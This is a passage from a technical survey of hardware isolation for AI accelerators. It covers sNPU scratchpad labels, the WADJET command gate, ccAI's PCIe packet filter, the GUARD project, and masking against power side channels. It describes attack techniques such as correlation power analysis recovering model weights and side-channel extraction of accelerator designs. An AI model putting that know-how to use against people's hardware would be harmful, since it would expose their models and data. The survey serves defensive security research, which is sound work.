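The second component, the Isolator, adds one bit to each line of the scratchpad to mark its contents as secure or ordinary. Each NPU core has a similar bit, which only trusted software can set. A scratchpad line holds at least 128 bits, so the extra bit adds less than 1% to the scratchpad's size. In the prototype, each core's 256 KB scratchpad would need about 2 KB for these bits.

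If several cores share a scratchpad, an ordinary core cannot read or write a secure line. A secure core can use any line, but the line then becomes secure. Suppose a secure task is running a face-recognition model on one core while an ordinary task runs a game on another. Both use a shared scratchpad whose lines all start as ordinary:

| Step | Access | Result | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
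| 1 | Secure core writes weights to line 12 | Allowed | Secure |
| 2 | Ordinary core reads line 12 | Refused | Secure |
| 3 | Ordinary core writes to line 12 | Refused | Secure |
| 4 | Ordinary core writes its own data to line 13 | Allowed | Ordinary |
| 5 | Secure core reads line 13 | Allowed | Secure |
| 6 | Ordinary core reads line 13 | Refused | Secure |
| 7 | Trusted software resets line 12 | Allowed | Ordinary |
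| 8 | Ordinary core reads line 12 | Allowed | Ordinary |

The hardware blocks the theft in step 2 and the tampering in step 3. In step 5, however, the secure task reads data that the ordinary task chose, and the ordinary task then loses access to its own line. Trusted software has to prevent this by checking that the two tasks use separate parts of the scratchpad. Step 8 is safe only if the weights have already been erased, because changing a label does not change the data. Feng and colleagues describe the reset instruction but do not mention this erasure.

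Different rules apply to a scratchpad that belongs to a single core, where tasks take turns. A core can read a line only if the line's label matches its own, but it can write to any line, which then takes the core's label. An ordinary task that follows a secure one can therefore overwrite the secure task's data but not read it. If the secure task returns and tries to read an overwritten line, the hardware blocks the read, so the task does not compute with data an attacker has planted.

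A one-bit label cannot separate two ordinary tasks, because both have the same label. LeftoverLocals worked between ordinary programs, so sNPU would stop it only if the victim ran as a secure task. Two secure tasks also share a label, and the prototype relies on trusted software to keep them apart. Feng and colleagues suggest using more bits to create more groups.

### Messages, layouts and the monitor

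The cores in a large NPU can send results directly to each other over an on-chip network, which is faster than going through memory. This gives an attacker another way to reach a victim's data, because a hostile driver could place its own task on the core that will receive it.

sNPU adds the sending core's label to the start of each message. The receiving core checks the label before it accepts any data, so a secure core cannot send its results to an ordinary one by mistake. After a successful check, the channel stays locked to that sender until the transfer ends.

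Trusted software compares the assigned cores with the expected layout before it loads a task, because the labels do not show whether the task is running on the right cores. Suppose a task is written for four cores in a two-by-two square and sends some results to the core below. If the driver gives it four cores in a row instead, the core below is outside the task.

This software, the NPU Monitor, also assigns secure memory, checks a hash of the task's code and sets the labels. It has 12,854 lines of code, mostly for cryptography, whereas the NVDLA driver has 631,063. Keeping the driver outside the trusted computing base therefore greatly reduces the code that has to be correct. The base still includes the modified NPU, the processor's secure mode and all the other software in the secure world.

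### Flushing and fixed partitions

The simplest alternative is to flush the scratchpad whenever the NPU switches tasks. If a task has not finished, the system must first save its data and later restore it. In the prototype, flushing after every tile slowed the networks by about 25%. Flushing less often reduced the slowdown but made urgent tasks wait longer. Flushing also cannot protect tasks that use the scratchpad at the same time.

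The 25% figure probably overstates the overhead of fixing LeftoverLocals. A program that has finished has nothing to save, so overwriting its leftover data should take much less time than a full flush and restore.

Another option is to give each task a fixed part of the scratchpad. Feng and colleagues ran pairs of networks with a quarter, half or three-quarters of the space reserved for the secure one, and no single division suited every pair. The division made little difference to YOLO-lite and MobileNet, two small image networks, but AlexNet and the language model BERT slowed considerably when they had too little space.

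With labels, the driver can change how space is divided between the tasks while they run. The driver can remain untrusted because the hardware enforces the labels under any allocation. Separating allocation from protection is probably sNPU's most useful idea, since the driver can then fit the allocation to the workload without changing the security rules.

### The evidence from the FPGA

Feng and colleagues built the prototype with Chipyard, adding their circuits and an on-chip network to Gemmini. The prototype had ten accelerator cores, each with a 16-by-16 matrix unit, and 16 GB/s of memory bandwidth. They ran six neural networks on it: GoogleNet, AlexNet, YOLO-lite, MobileNet, ResNet and BERT. Their measurements exclude the time to copy each task and decrypt its model, which the system can do in advance.

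| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| An IOMMU slowed the networks by up to nearly 20%; the Guarder had almost no effect | Whole networks run in FireSim on an FPGA |
| Checking messages between cores added no delay | Test transfers and whole networks in FireSim |
| The new circuits added about 1% to FPGA memory use and very little logic | Resource count from the software that fits the design to an FPGA |
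| The Guarder's energy use is negligible | Inferred from the number of checks |
| Ordinary tasks cannot read secure data | Argued from the access rules, with no attack tests reported |

The 20% slowdown applies to an IOMMU that stores only four translations. With 32, the slowdown was still nearly 10%. The improvement from "up to 20% to zero" therefore depends partly on how many translations the IOMMU that the Guarder replaces can store.

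FireSim is a simulator that runs on an FPGA, so the prototype's 1 GHz clock speed is simulated. *Programmable Data Layouts via On-The-Fly Data Transformation* (2026) describes a similar setup in which an FPGA running at 100 MHz models a 1 GHz chip. The simulator pauses parts of the design when necessary so that the FPGA's slower speed does not distort the results.

The simulated memory can still differ from real memory. *Bridging Simulation and Silicon* (Barai, Kamalakkannan and colleagues, 2025) compared FireSim models of two commercial RISC-V processors with the hardware. In tests dominated by DRAM, the models achieved only 28–43% of the real performance, partly because FireSim supported only DDR3, an older type of memory than the real machines used. A calculation that rarely used memory ran at nearly the right speed on the model of the larger processor.

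The speed of the simulated DRAM matters for the IOMMU because it reads its tables from DRAM when a translation isn't cached. If the simulated DRAM is slower than a phone's, the prototype overstates the benefit of avoiding those reads. The Guarder's own measured overhead should be more reliable, because its registers are on the chip.

*Topology-Aware Virtualization over Inter-Core Connected Neural Processing Units* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar IOMMU slowdown in a related prototype. The prototype, vNPU, extends Gemmini to divide a chip's cores among several virtual machines. Translating addresses page by page slowed six models by an average of 20% with four stored translations and by more than 9% with 32. vNPU translates whole blocks instead, which reduced the slowdown to about 4%. The two teams share several members and used the same tools, so their results are not fully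 independent.

The lack of attack tests is a more serious gap in the evidence for sNPU. In a basic test, a secure task would fill the scratchpad with a known value and an ordinary task would then look for it. With the protection switched off, the ordinary task should find the value. The prototype could also have run a hostile driver that assigned the wrong cores or reused a secure line. Such tests can reveal mistakes in the circuit even when the written rules are sound. For example, running Linux exposed unauthorised memory reads in Gemmini that simpler tests had missed.

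FireSim would be fast enough to test access rules, but too slow to test attacks that require days of observation. Barai and colleagues' models ran at 15 to 60 MHz, and programs that took about ten seconds on real hardware took a few hours.

### WADJET: approving a whole job

sNPU labels data but does not check every command that the driver sends to the accelerator. In November 2026, El-Hadedy (2026), in *WADJET*, reported an FPGA prototype that does. It is designed for accelerators that the processor controls by writing to registers. The accelerator normally accepts each write separately and starts when it receives the last one, so a hostile driver can change an address or repeat an old job.

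WADJET puts a gate between the processor and an unmodified accelerator:

1. A trusted authority on a separate board prepares the complete list of 12 register writes for a job. It adds a sequence number, encrypts the list and attaches an authentication tag.
2. The untrusted processor passes this sealed job to the gate, which is its only route to the accelerator's registers.
3. The gate decrypts the job into a holding buffer. It checks the tag and confirms that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before.
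4. The gate records the number as used, then writes the 12 values to the accelerator, with the start command last.

Recording the number before the first write means that nobody can resubmit a job that fails halfway through.

Checking the whole list also prevents a driver from combining parts of two approved jobs. El-Hadedy tested 11,000 such combinations in a software model. When each write carried its own tag, the model accelerator started 8,000 unapproved jobs, and the other 3,000 combinations happened to match an approved job. A counter that required every write to arrive in exact sequence stopped the unapproved jobs from starting, but some of their values still reached the registers, whereas none did under WADJET's rule.

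The hardware tests used a Zynq-7020, a chip that combines a processor with FPGA logic. The accelerator ran the matrix calculations of a small language model, with 210 jobs per pass. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It rejected all 12,600 jobs that El-Hadedy had altered and all 2,100 that he had repeated, and it accepted a new approved job after each rejection.

These tests show that the gate acts correctly on the result of the tag check. They do not measure the chance of forging a tag, which depends on the strength of the cipher. El-Hadedy also formally proved that, for every possible input, the gate's code issues no write without a valid tag and a new sequence number. He then inserted 12 faults into the code, one at a time, and the proof failed each time, as it should. The proof treats the cipher circuit as a black box and does not cover the final FPGA layout. Even so, testing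 attacks on hardware and proving the rules on the design code together give much stronger evidence than either would alone.

Starting a job took about 13 microseconds instead of 3. The accelerator's jobs lasted 0.7 to 2.1 milliseconds, so the extra 10 microseconds or so added 0.5% to 1.4% to their running time. On a faster accelerator with 50-microsecond jobs, the same delay would add 20%. These figures exclude the time the authority needs to seal and deliver each job. The gate uses about three-quarters as much general-purpose logic as the accelerator, although that accelerator is small.

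WADJET could help with the problem that requests on NVDLA's configuration bus carry no information about their sender. Its gate does not need to identify the sender because the approval comes with the job, so it also protects against a hostile operating system.

The gate does not isolate one task's data from another's, and an approved job can still leave values in the accelerator's on-chip memory. El-Hadedy also excludes side channels, physical attacks and denial of service, and assumes that untrusted software cannot reset or reconfigure the FPGA logic. Such a reset would clear the gate's key and its record of used numbers. The chip's processor can normally perform one, so a product would have to restrict that ability to trusted software, which the prototype does not do.

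### Taking turns with the whole accelerator

Other recent designs avoid sharing by giving one task the entire accelerator. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) switches a phone's NPU between normal and secure use. During secure use, a monitor removes the NPU's control registers from the memory that the main operating system can reach. The existing driver still runs the NPU, but inside a sandbox. This design needs no labels in the scratchpad, but ordinary tasks cannot use the NPU until the secure task releases it.

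*Tessera* (2026) describes a design that decrypts weights directly into the NPU's on-chip memory and blocks the processor from reading them there. The design uses a memory-management unit similar to an IOMMU. This unit has to be part of the trusted computing base because misconfiguring it would expose the weights.

*Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that Apple's accelerator also has an exclusive mode, which gives one task the whole engine after a power cycle. In ordinary shared use, a program can measure delays to detect whether another program is using the engine, and roughly how much. This leak is mild, at about 20 to 50 bits per second, and does not reveal weights or inputs. sNPU's threat model excludes this kind of side channel. Labels on scratchpad lines would not remove it, because the delays come from sharing the hardware, not from reading forbidden data.

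### From ten cores to a data centre

The FPGA results are good evidence that isolation can add little overhead on a small NPU, but much weaker evidence that it would on a data-centre GPU. sNPU's ten cores had 2.5 MB of scratchpad in total, while an H100 has about 33 MB of fast memory in its 132 cores and another 50 MB of shared cache.

The cache is a bigger obstacle than the size. Software can put data in any free scratchpad line, so sNPU can relabel lines easily. In a cache, each line holds a copy of data from a particular memory address. Labels could still block forbidden reads, but one tenant's data would push out another's, and the delays could reveal what each was doing.

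A cloud service also needs more than two labels. NVIDIA's MIG feature can divide a GPU into up to seven parts. Labelling seven tenants and a trusted system would take three bits per line, or 2.3% of a 128-bit line. Distinguishing 1,000 tenants would take ten bits, or nearly 8%. Larger lines would reduce this overhead, but the space would then have to be divided among tenants in larger units.

Memory use is less predictable too. The Guarder works well because a task uses a few continuous blocks of memory, but a service that answers many users at once keeps assigning and freeing memory for each conversation's intermediate results. vNPU avoids this problem by reserving a fixed amount in advance, and Feng, Xu and colleagues leave dynamic allocation to future work. They also recommend ordinary page-by-page translation for tasks that read memory at random.

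vNPU shows how quickly an FPGA runs out of space. The team could fit only eight cores and 4 MB of scratchpad, so they used a separate software simulator for chips with 36 or 48 cores and more than 1 GB of on-chip memory. In this simulator, a language model that needed 36 cores ran up to 1.92 times as fast as it did with fixed partitions, which could provide only 24. vNPU also trusts the hypervisor, so its isolation would not protect customers from a hostile cloud operator.

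*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (October 2026), a study of a cryptographic add-on for GPUs, handles this difference in scale by reporting three experiments without combining their timings: software on a real NVIDIA A100 with the new module emulated, a small version of the module on an FPGA, and a simulation of the module inside the GPU. The researchers also note that their single FPGA board, with an emulated partner, can show that the module works but not that two independent parties are protected from each other. A similar study of task isolation could test the access rules and attacks on an FPGA, then use a GPU simulator to estimate the overhead at full size.

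## FPGA prototypes attached to commercial accelerators: filtering traffic on the bus

Researchers can test a defence with an unmodified, full-size commercial GPU by putting the defence on the GPU's connection to the rest of the computer. That connection is usually PCIe, the standard bus between a server's processor and its add-in devices, and an FPGA can serve as the bus controller.

There is also practical demand for such a device because many accelerators in use have no built-in protection. In *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) observe that only a small fraction of the machines cloud customers can rent have a TEE. A customer with a private model may have to choose between running it slowly on a protected processor and running it fast on an unprotected accelerator. Newer standards for protecting PCIe links do not help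 older hardware because both the processor and the accelerator must support them.

### From HETEE to ccAI

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes HETEE, an early design of this kind. A PCIe switch connects each GPU either to the ordinary server or to a trusted controller. Before a private task, the controller disconnects the GPU from the server, resets it to erase anything the last user left, and then runs the GPU's driver itself. The team partially implemented this with an FPGA and unmodified NVIDIA GPUs, and measured an average throughput loss of 12.34% when running models and 9.87% when training them. Customers also had to adapt their programs to HETEE's interface.

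In *ccAI*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid that extra work. Their design runs the manufacturer's driver and the customer's application unchanged on the server, inside a virtual machine that the processor protects with a TEE such as Intel's TDX. It adds a controller between the accelerator and the bus, and a small program called the Adaptor in the virtual machine. The Adaptor encrypts data leaving the virtual machine. The controller decrypts it just before it reaches the accelerator, because most older accelerators lack the circuits to do so.

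### Sorting packets by their headers

PCIe carries everything in packets. A packet's header gives its type, the IDs of the sending device and the target, and the memory address it concerns. The payload holds any data. Unlike NVDLA's configuration requests, a PCIe packet identifies its sender.

The controller compares each header with two tables of rules. The first is a coarse check that admits memory reads and writes from the authorised virtual machine and discards everything else. The second looks at the packet's type, sender, target and address, and selects one of the remaining three treatments:

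| Type of packet | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Requests from another virtual machine or an unknown device | Discard |
| Protected against reading and writing | Weights, prompts, results | Encrypt or decrypt the payload and check its authentication tag |
| Protected against writing | Commands to the accelerator's registers, non-secret model code | Leave the payload readable, but check its integrity and whether the command is acceptable |
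| Fully accessible | Interrupts, read requests that carry no data | Pass unchanged |

Encrypting only the sensitive packets saves work, but a mistake in the rules could leave secret data unencrypted. The virtual machine can update the rules while the system runs, and it sends them encrypted so that the cloud operator cannot substitute others.

### One weight transfer and one forbidden command

Suppose a customer's application loads a model's weights onto the accelerator:

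1. The application asks the manufacturer's driver to copy the weights, as it would on any server.
2. The controller collects the addresses and sizes of the DMA transfers and writes them to a buffer in the virtual machine's memory.
3. The Adaptor reads this list, encrypts the weights with AES-128 and puts the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that devices outside the virtual machine can reach.
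4. When the whole region is ready, the Adaptor notifies the controller.
5. The packets arrive at the controller. The first table confirms that they come from the right virtual machine. In the second, their addresses fall in the range for sensitive data, so they need decryption.
6. The controller separates each header from its payload, finds the right key, checks the tag and decrypts the payload. It then puts the packet back together and sends it to the accelerator.

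The controller encrypts the results and sends them back by the same route to the Adaptor, which decrypts them. A probe on the server's PCIe bus would record only ciphertext and the packet headers, which must stay readable for the bus to deliver the packets.

A hostile hypervisor might try to change the register that holds the location of the accelerator's page tables, which determine what memory the accelerator uses. Its packet would carry the wrong sender ID, so it would match no rule in the first table and the controller would discard it.

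An attacker with a malicious device on the bus might forge the virtual machine's ID and get a packet past the first table. The second table would send the packet for an integrity check, which it would fail because the attacker does not have the key. Resending a recorded genuine packet should also fail, because each encryption uses a fresh starting value and the controller checks the order of arriving packets.

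When a task ends, the controller resets the accelerator to clear its memory, caches and registers. This should prevent leaks like LeftoverLocals between successive customers, provided the reset erases everything.

### The prototype

Wang and colleagues built the controller on an Intel Agilex 7 FPGA and connected it to a server with a 96-core processor. They tested five accelerators: NVIDIA's A100, T4 and RTX 4090, Tenstorrent's N150d and Enflame's S60. They ran nine language models, from OPT with 1.3 billion parameters to Babel with 83 billion, and compressed the largest ones to fit.

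The first version was extremely slow. The Adaptor repeatedly queried the controller about each transfer, and every such read across the bus makes the processor wait for a reply. Three changes fixed this:

- The controller now writes the details of many transfers to the virtual machine's memory at once, where the Adaptor can read them without using the bus.
- The Adaptor sends one notification for a whole region of data instead of one for each piece.
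- The Adaptor encrypts with the processor's built-in AES instructions and spreads the work over several cores.

Together these changes cut response times by 87% to 90%. Wang and colleagues did not measure the changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from faster encryption and how much from fewer messages.

The table gives the increase in the time to produce a complete answer with the final version.

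| Test | Conditions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 2,048 tokens | Llama 2 7B on an A100, one question at a time | 0.05–0.71% |
| 1 to 96 questions at once | Llama 2 7B on an A100, 128 tokens | 0.50–5.67% |
| Nine models | A100, one question of 512 tokens | 0.02–4.76% |
| Five accelerators | Llama 2 7B or OPT 1.3B, one question of 512 tokens | 0.34–2.40% |
| PCIe link at half or a quarter of its bandwidth | Llama 2 7B on an A100, one question of 512 tokens | About 4.5% |

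The headline range of 0.05% to 5.67% comes from the first two rows and excludes the delay before the first word of an answer, which increased by up to 6.13%. That increase is hardly a problem for users, because the delay was under a second in the test concerned.

The smallest figures are probably noise. Two A100 tests with the same model and settings gave slowdowns of 0.68% and 0.58%, so a difference of 0.05% is effectively too small to measure. ccAI's overhead rose from 0.68% at full link speed to 4.55% at half speed, then stayed about the same at quarter speed, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it does not increase when bandwidth is limited.

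### What the slowdown is measured against

Wang and colleagues call their baseline "Vanilla" or the "native system" and do not define it further. A protected virtual machine has its own overhead, so if the baseline also ran in one, the published figures cover only what ccAI adds to it, and a customer moving from an ordinary server would see a larger slowdown. Similarly, if the FPGA stayed in the path during the baseline runs, the figures would exclude any delay from passing through it.

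The workload also favours a defence on the bus. Llama 2 7B has about 14 GB of weights at two bytes each, but they cross the bus once and then stay in the accelerator's memory. A question of 512 tokens is only about 2 KB. The measurements start when the user asks a question, so they exclude the loading of the weights, when the controller decrypts the most data.

One test put more traffic on the bus by restricting the A100's memory, so that the GPU had to keep moving its record of the conversation to and from the server. The restriction alone reduced performance to about 83% of normal, and adding ccAI reduced it by less than another 2%. This is good evidence that the design can handle moderate traffic. Training across many GPUs would be a much harder test, and nobody has reported one for ccAI.

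Wang and colleagues contrast their result with a slowdown of more than 20% for the H100's built-in protection. They took that figure from other studies, so the comparison does not show that an external controller is faster.

### The threat model against the hardware

The link between the controller and the accelerator carries plaintext, so a probe there would defeat the encryption. ccAI therefore seals both devices in a chassis with pressure and temperature sensors. The controller's root of trust reads the sensors regularly and includes their status in its attestation, so a customer can check that the chassis is intact before sending data. Wang and colleagues do not report testing the chassis, although the security they claim for the whole design against physical attackers depends on it.

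Petrie and Aarne worry that an attacker could disconnect retrofitted hardware, but this threatens ccAI less than flexHEG. If an attacker disconnects ccAI's controller, the accelerator receives only ciphertext, because the keys are in the controller and the virtual machine. The attacker would instead have to keep the controller working and tap the short link between it and the accelerator.

ccAI also assumes that the accelerator's firmware is free of malicious code. The firmware handles the decrypted weights, and the controller cannot see what happens inside the chip. Malicious firmware could try to hide data in packets that the controller passes unchanged, or carry out a reset without erasing everything. ccAI can use the accelerator's own root of trust to check the firmware's integrity, if it has one. For accelerators without one, Wang and colleagues suggest a software-based check, which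 is generally weaker because no protected hardware vouches for the answer.

Side channels and denial of service are outside the threat model. An observer can still see how many packets cross the bus and when, which might reveal the length of a prompt or an answer.

The team reports that ccAI adds 3,100 lines of software and the controller's circuits to the trusted computing base. But the base also contains the operating system and the accelerator's driver inside the virtual machine, since a flaw in either could expose data before the Adaptor encrypts it. Trusting them makes ccAI's base much larger than sNPU's, but lets ccAI run the manufacturer's software unchanged.

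The most important gap is the lack of attack tests. Wang and colleagues argue from the design that ccAI would stop each kind of attack, but they do not report testing the prototype with forged, altered or repeated packets. A test like the one El-Hadedy ran on WADJET would need a second virtual machine and a second FPGA to act as the malicious device, which is modest equipment for a team that had already built the controller.

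### More than one accelerator

Each controller in the prototype serves one accelerator that belongs to one virtual machine. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future version could serve several accelerators, or several customers sharing one divided GPU, by giving each its own keys and rules. The prototype does not support accelerators with a different connector, such as NVIDIA's SXM modules. Adapting it would require a published packet format, so for these accelerators the design would depend on the manufacturer.

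Traffic between GPUs linked by NVLink bypasses the controller, so those GPUs would have to share one sealed enclosure, as they would with flexHEG. The built-in protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypts traffic over NVLink as well as PCIe, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Dhar and colleagues designed a controller for whole racks of older devices. Devices with their own TEE communicate directly, so only traffic to or from the unprotected ones passes through the controller, which reduces the risk of a bottleneck. They reported average overheads of 1.5% to 5% and estimated that one controller could support up to 2,236 NPUs running an image-recognition network. Its circuits would take up 0.46 mm² in a 28 nm process, which suggests that a manufactured controller could be far smaller and cheaper than a large FPGA. The area comes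 from a completed layout, not a fabricated chip.

A larger system also gives the cloud operator more ways to interfere. The operator could wire two unprotected devices together and bypass the controller, or assign two customers to the same memory. Dhar and colleagues therefore require a secure physical perimeter around the older devices, and their system checks each resource allocation before a customer's task can use it.

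Wang and colleagues announced on the closing slide of their conference talk that a ccAI product had been released. They gave no measurements for it, so the evidence still comes from the FPGA prototype.

### The GUARD project

The US military has a different reason to protect commercial GPUs with hardware outside the chip, since an enemy may capture the equipment. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* describes GUARD, a $4.8 million project led by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. GUARD aims to combine NVIDIA GPUs with a separate "root of security" in a small, low-power module. The module would protect stored data and check that the surroundings are safe before allowing the GPU to process critical information. The project also covers side-channel attacks during boot, which ccAI's threat model excludes.

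The University of Maryland, which announced its part in *UMD, Partners Receive $31M for Semiconductor Research* (2024), is studying side-channel leaks and other vulnerabilities, and the research organisation Battelle is modelling the module's security. The plan is to raise the technology from level 2–3 on the department's nine-level readiness scale, a concept or early proof of concept, to level 5, where components work together in realistic conditions but are still well short of a product.

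GUARD has not published any test results. The Midwest Microelectronics Consortium (MMEC), which manages the project, still wrote in its August 2026 fact sheet, *GPU Unified Architecture for Resilient Defense (GUARD)*, that it "will develop" a prototype. MMEC promises proof-of-concept demonstrations and security testing, but the fact sheet has no figures for speed, power or resistance to attack. Military projects often keep such results confidential, so the lack of published results is weak evidence about progress. But outsiders cannot yet use GUARD as evidence of how well an external component protects a GPU.

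### Commercial products and open designs as test subjects

A test with commercial products can show whether a defence works with software that researchers cannot inspect. ccAI's rules had to let through every packet that three companies' drivers needed, and one missing rule could have stopped an accelerator from working. A test on Gemmini or NVDLA could not show this compatibility, because researchers can read and change those designs' drivers. The A100 also ran at its real speed with its real memory, so the measured slowdown does not depend on how a simulator models either.

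However, running ordinary programs successfully shows only that the filter doesn't block the traffic they need. A filter with too broad a rule would have let the same programs run with the same timings.

Researchers can inspect an open accelerator much more closely than a commercial GPU. They can check whether any weights remain in the scratchpad after a reset, insert a fault to confirm that a test detects it, or prove that a forbidden request never reaches a register. They can also change how the chip separates two tasks. With a commercial GPU, they can search for leftover data only in the parts of the chip that a program can read.

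The two kinds of test could share one controller. Researchers could first connect it to an open accelerator on a second FPGA, attack the controller with forged packets and watch the accelerator's internal state. They could then attach the same controller to a commercial GPU to measure compatibility and speed. They would still have to trust the GPU manufacturer's claim that a reset clears the memory they cannot read.

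## Fabricated test chips: protection against power and electromagnetic leakage

sNPU, WADJET and ccAI all exclude power draw and electromagnetic radiation from their threat models. Since engineers have to measure this leakage on the finished chip, a few university groups have manufactured small accelerators with defences against it built in. Two of the best documented come from Anantha Chandrakasan's group at MIT.

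### Why power depends on data

A digital circuit draws extra current whenever its wires switch between 0 and 1, and the number of switches depends on the data. *BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a microcontroller's memory bus. Every line of the bus starts at 0 before a read, and each 1 in the value charges one line. Reading 7 (00000111 in binary) charges three lines, while reading 255 charges eight. The changing currents also produce electromagnetic radiation, which a nearby probe can pick up without touching the chip.

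A single trace is usually too noisy to reveal such a small difference, so attackers use correlation power analysis, which tests guesses at the secret against many traces recorded with known inputs. Ganesan and colleagues needed only 100 traces to recover every weight of a tiny network on an Arm microcontroller. A larger network would not necessarily require more, because the attacker can reuse the same traces for each weight.

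Details of an accelerator's design may be much easier to obtain than the model's weights, as Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) showed in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*. They studied designs generated by the FINN compiler, which lets users choose how much of the work runs in parallel and how many bits represent each number.

Lomet and colleagues built eight versions of an accelerator that recognises handwritten digits, with four levels of parallelism and either 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. A sensor elsewhere on the same FPGA recorded 800 power traces from each version. They trained a classifier on most of these traces and tested it on the rest. It identified the level of parallelism and the bit width with an average accuracy of 96.7% from one trace and 99.96% from an average of four. Random guessing would average 37.5% (25% for parallelism and 50% for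 bit width).

The attack worked while Linux was running on the same chip and the accelerator was processing several images at once, both of which add noise. However, the attacker already knew the network and the eight possible designs, and had a sensor synchronised with the accelerator's clock. All layers used the same settings, and varying them by layer would create far more possible combinations. The attack does not recover weights, but it removes one obstacle to doing so, because most attacks on weights assume that the attacker knows the hardware design.

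### Splitting a number into shares

Masking splits a secret value into random shares so that no single share reveals it. Suppose a chip needs to hide the number 7, using arithmetic modulo 16, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 15. It picks a random number, say 12, as the first share. The second share must then be 11:

7 = 12 + 11 mod 16

On the next run, the shares might be 3 and 4. Each share takes every value from 0 to 15 equally often, so someone who measures the power used to process only one share learns nothing about the 7.

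The chip can multiply the secret by a public number, such as 3, without putting the shares together:

- 12 × 3 = 36 = 4 mod 16
- 11 × 3 = 33 = 1 mod 16
- 4 + 1 = 5 = 21 mod 16

This works for any public number *w*, because *w*(*x1* + *x2*) = *wx1* + *wx2*. A practical design would use a modulus larger than any expected result, so that a result such as 21 would not be reduced to a smaller number.

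An accelerator may need to hide both the weight and the input. Splitting each into two shares gives four products: *w1x1*, *w1x2*, *w2x1* and *w2x2*. The order in which the chip adds them matters, because *w1x1* + *w1x2* equals *w1x*, which depends on the unmasked input.

Applying an activation function such as ReLU to each share separately gives the wrong result. In ordinary 4-bit signed arithmetic, the bit patterns for 8 to 15 represent −8 to −1, so the shares 12 and 11 represent −4 and −5. ReLU would turn both into 0, giving 0 instead of 7. The sign of the secret depends on both shares, including any carry when they are added, but adding them would expose the secret.

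One solution is to switch to Boolean masking for ReLU. Boolean shares combine by XOR instead of addition, which makes it easier to work with a single bit such as the sign. Lee and colleagues note that converting safely between the two forms adds overhead. Another is to use Boolean masking throughout, but then every adder and multiplier needs a new circuit. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) reported that this increased the product of area and delay by 4.7 to 5.4 times.

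### Threshold implementations and fresh randomness

Masking can fail in a real circuit even when the mathematics is right. Signals reach a gate at slightly different times, so its output may switch back and forth before it settles. If the gate receives every share of a secret, this extra switching can depend on the secret.

A threshold implementation avoids this problem by splitting each bit into at least three shares and dividing the circuit into parts, none of which receives all the shares of any input. For an AND gate with inputs *a* and *b*, the three output shares are:

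- *p1* = *a2b2* ⊕ *a2b3* ⊕ *a3b2*
- *p2* = *a3b3* ⊕ *a3b1* ⊕ *a1b3*
- *p3* = *a1b1* ⊕ *a1b2* ⊕ *a2b1*

Here ⊕ means XOR, and *a2b3* means *a2* AND *b3*. The first part never uses *a1* or *b1*, the second never uses *a2* or *b2*, and the third never uses *a3* or *b3*. Together they contain all nine products, so XORing the three output shares gives *a* AND *b*.

The output shares are not evenly distributed, though. If *a* and *b* are both 0, there are 16 equally likely ways to split them. Each of the four valid sets of output shares should appear four times, but 0, 0, 0 appears seven times and the other three sets appear three times each. This bias could leak information in a later gate. Designers usually correct it by XORing fresh random bits into the shares so that the bits cancel out in the final result. A large accelerator may need many random bits in every clock cycle, and generating them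 takes area and energy.

### Testing for leakage

Before trying to extract a secret, engineers usually check whether a chip's power depends on its data at all. They record one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs. They then compare the two groups at each moment in the trace using Welch's *t* statistic:

*t* = (*m1* − *m2*) / √(*s1*²/*n1* + *s2*²/*n2*)

For each group, *m* is the average power at that moment, *s*² is the variance and *n* is the number of traces. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 usually counts as evidence of leakage. At any one moment, chance alone would produce such a value about seven times in a million. A trace with 100,000 independent measurements would therefore produce 0.7 false alarms on average, so engineers should repeat the test and check whether such a value recurs at the same moment.

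A chip that leaks can still pass this test if too few traces are collected. Suppose the two averages differ by 0.5% of the standard deviation. With one million traces in each group, *t* is about 3.5 and the chip passes, but with two million, *t* is 5 and it fails.

The test also compares only averages. Masking may make the averages equal but leave a difference in the spread of the measurements, which a "second-order" attack can use. Dubey and colleagues added shuffling to their masked design to hinder such an attack. Testing with a different fixed input, probe position or temperature might also reveal a leak. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers broke one masked neural-network design through power leakage caused by heat.

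### The masked accelerator

*Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (Maji, 2022) presented MIT's first chip, which uses a threshold implementation to protect both weights and inputs. The main difficulty was energy use, which Lee and colleagues report increased by 37.9 times when this method was applied directly to the multiply-and-add circuits.

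The team reduced the increase to 5.5 times, partly by allowing only powers of two as weights. Multiplying by 8, for example, moves the bits three places to the left, and the chip can do this to each share separately. The restriction barely affected accuracy in tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures. Adding the results still requires masked AND gates, so the designers avoided combining related shares where possible and used fresh random bits elsewhere. A small cipher called Trivium, which also has a threshold implementation, generates these bits. The chip stores its weights encrypted and decrypts them in a masked circuit.

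The chip, made in a 28 nm process, occupies 0.159 mm² and runs at 125 MHz at 0.95 volts. Protection increased the energy for each multiply-and-add from 2.1 to 11.5 picojoules, the running time by 40% and the area by 64%. The unprotected circuit exceeded the *t*-test threshold after about 1,200 traces, while the protected one stayed within it for 2 million. Correlation attacks on the protected chip also failed.

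These tests average many runs, but an attacker may also compare many operations within a single trace, a method called horizontal power analysis. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* reports that the chip also protects its inputs against this method. According to Lee and colleagues, the chip shuffles the order in which it processes them.

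### The in-memory chip

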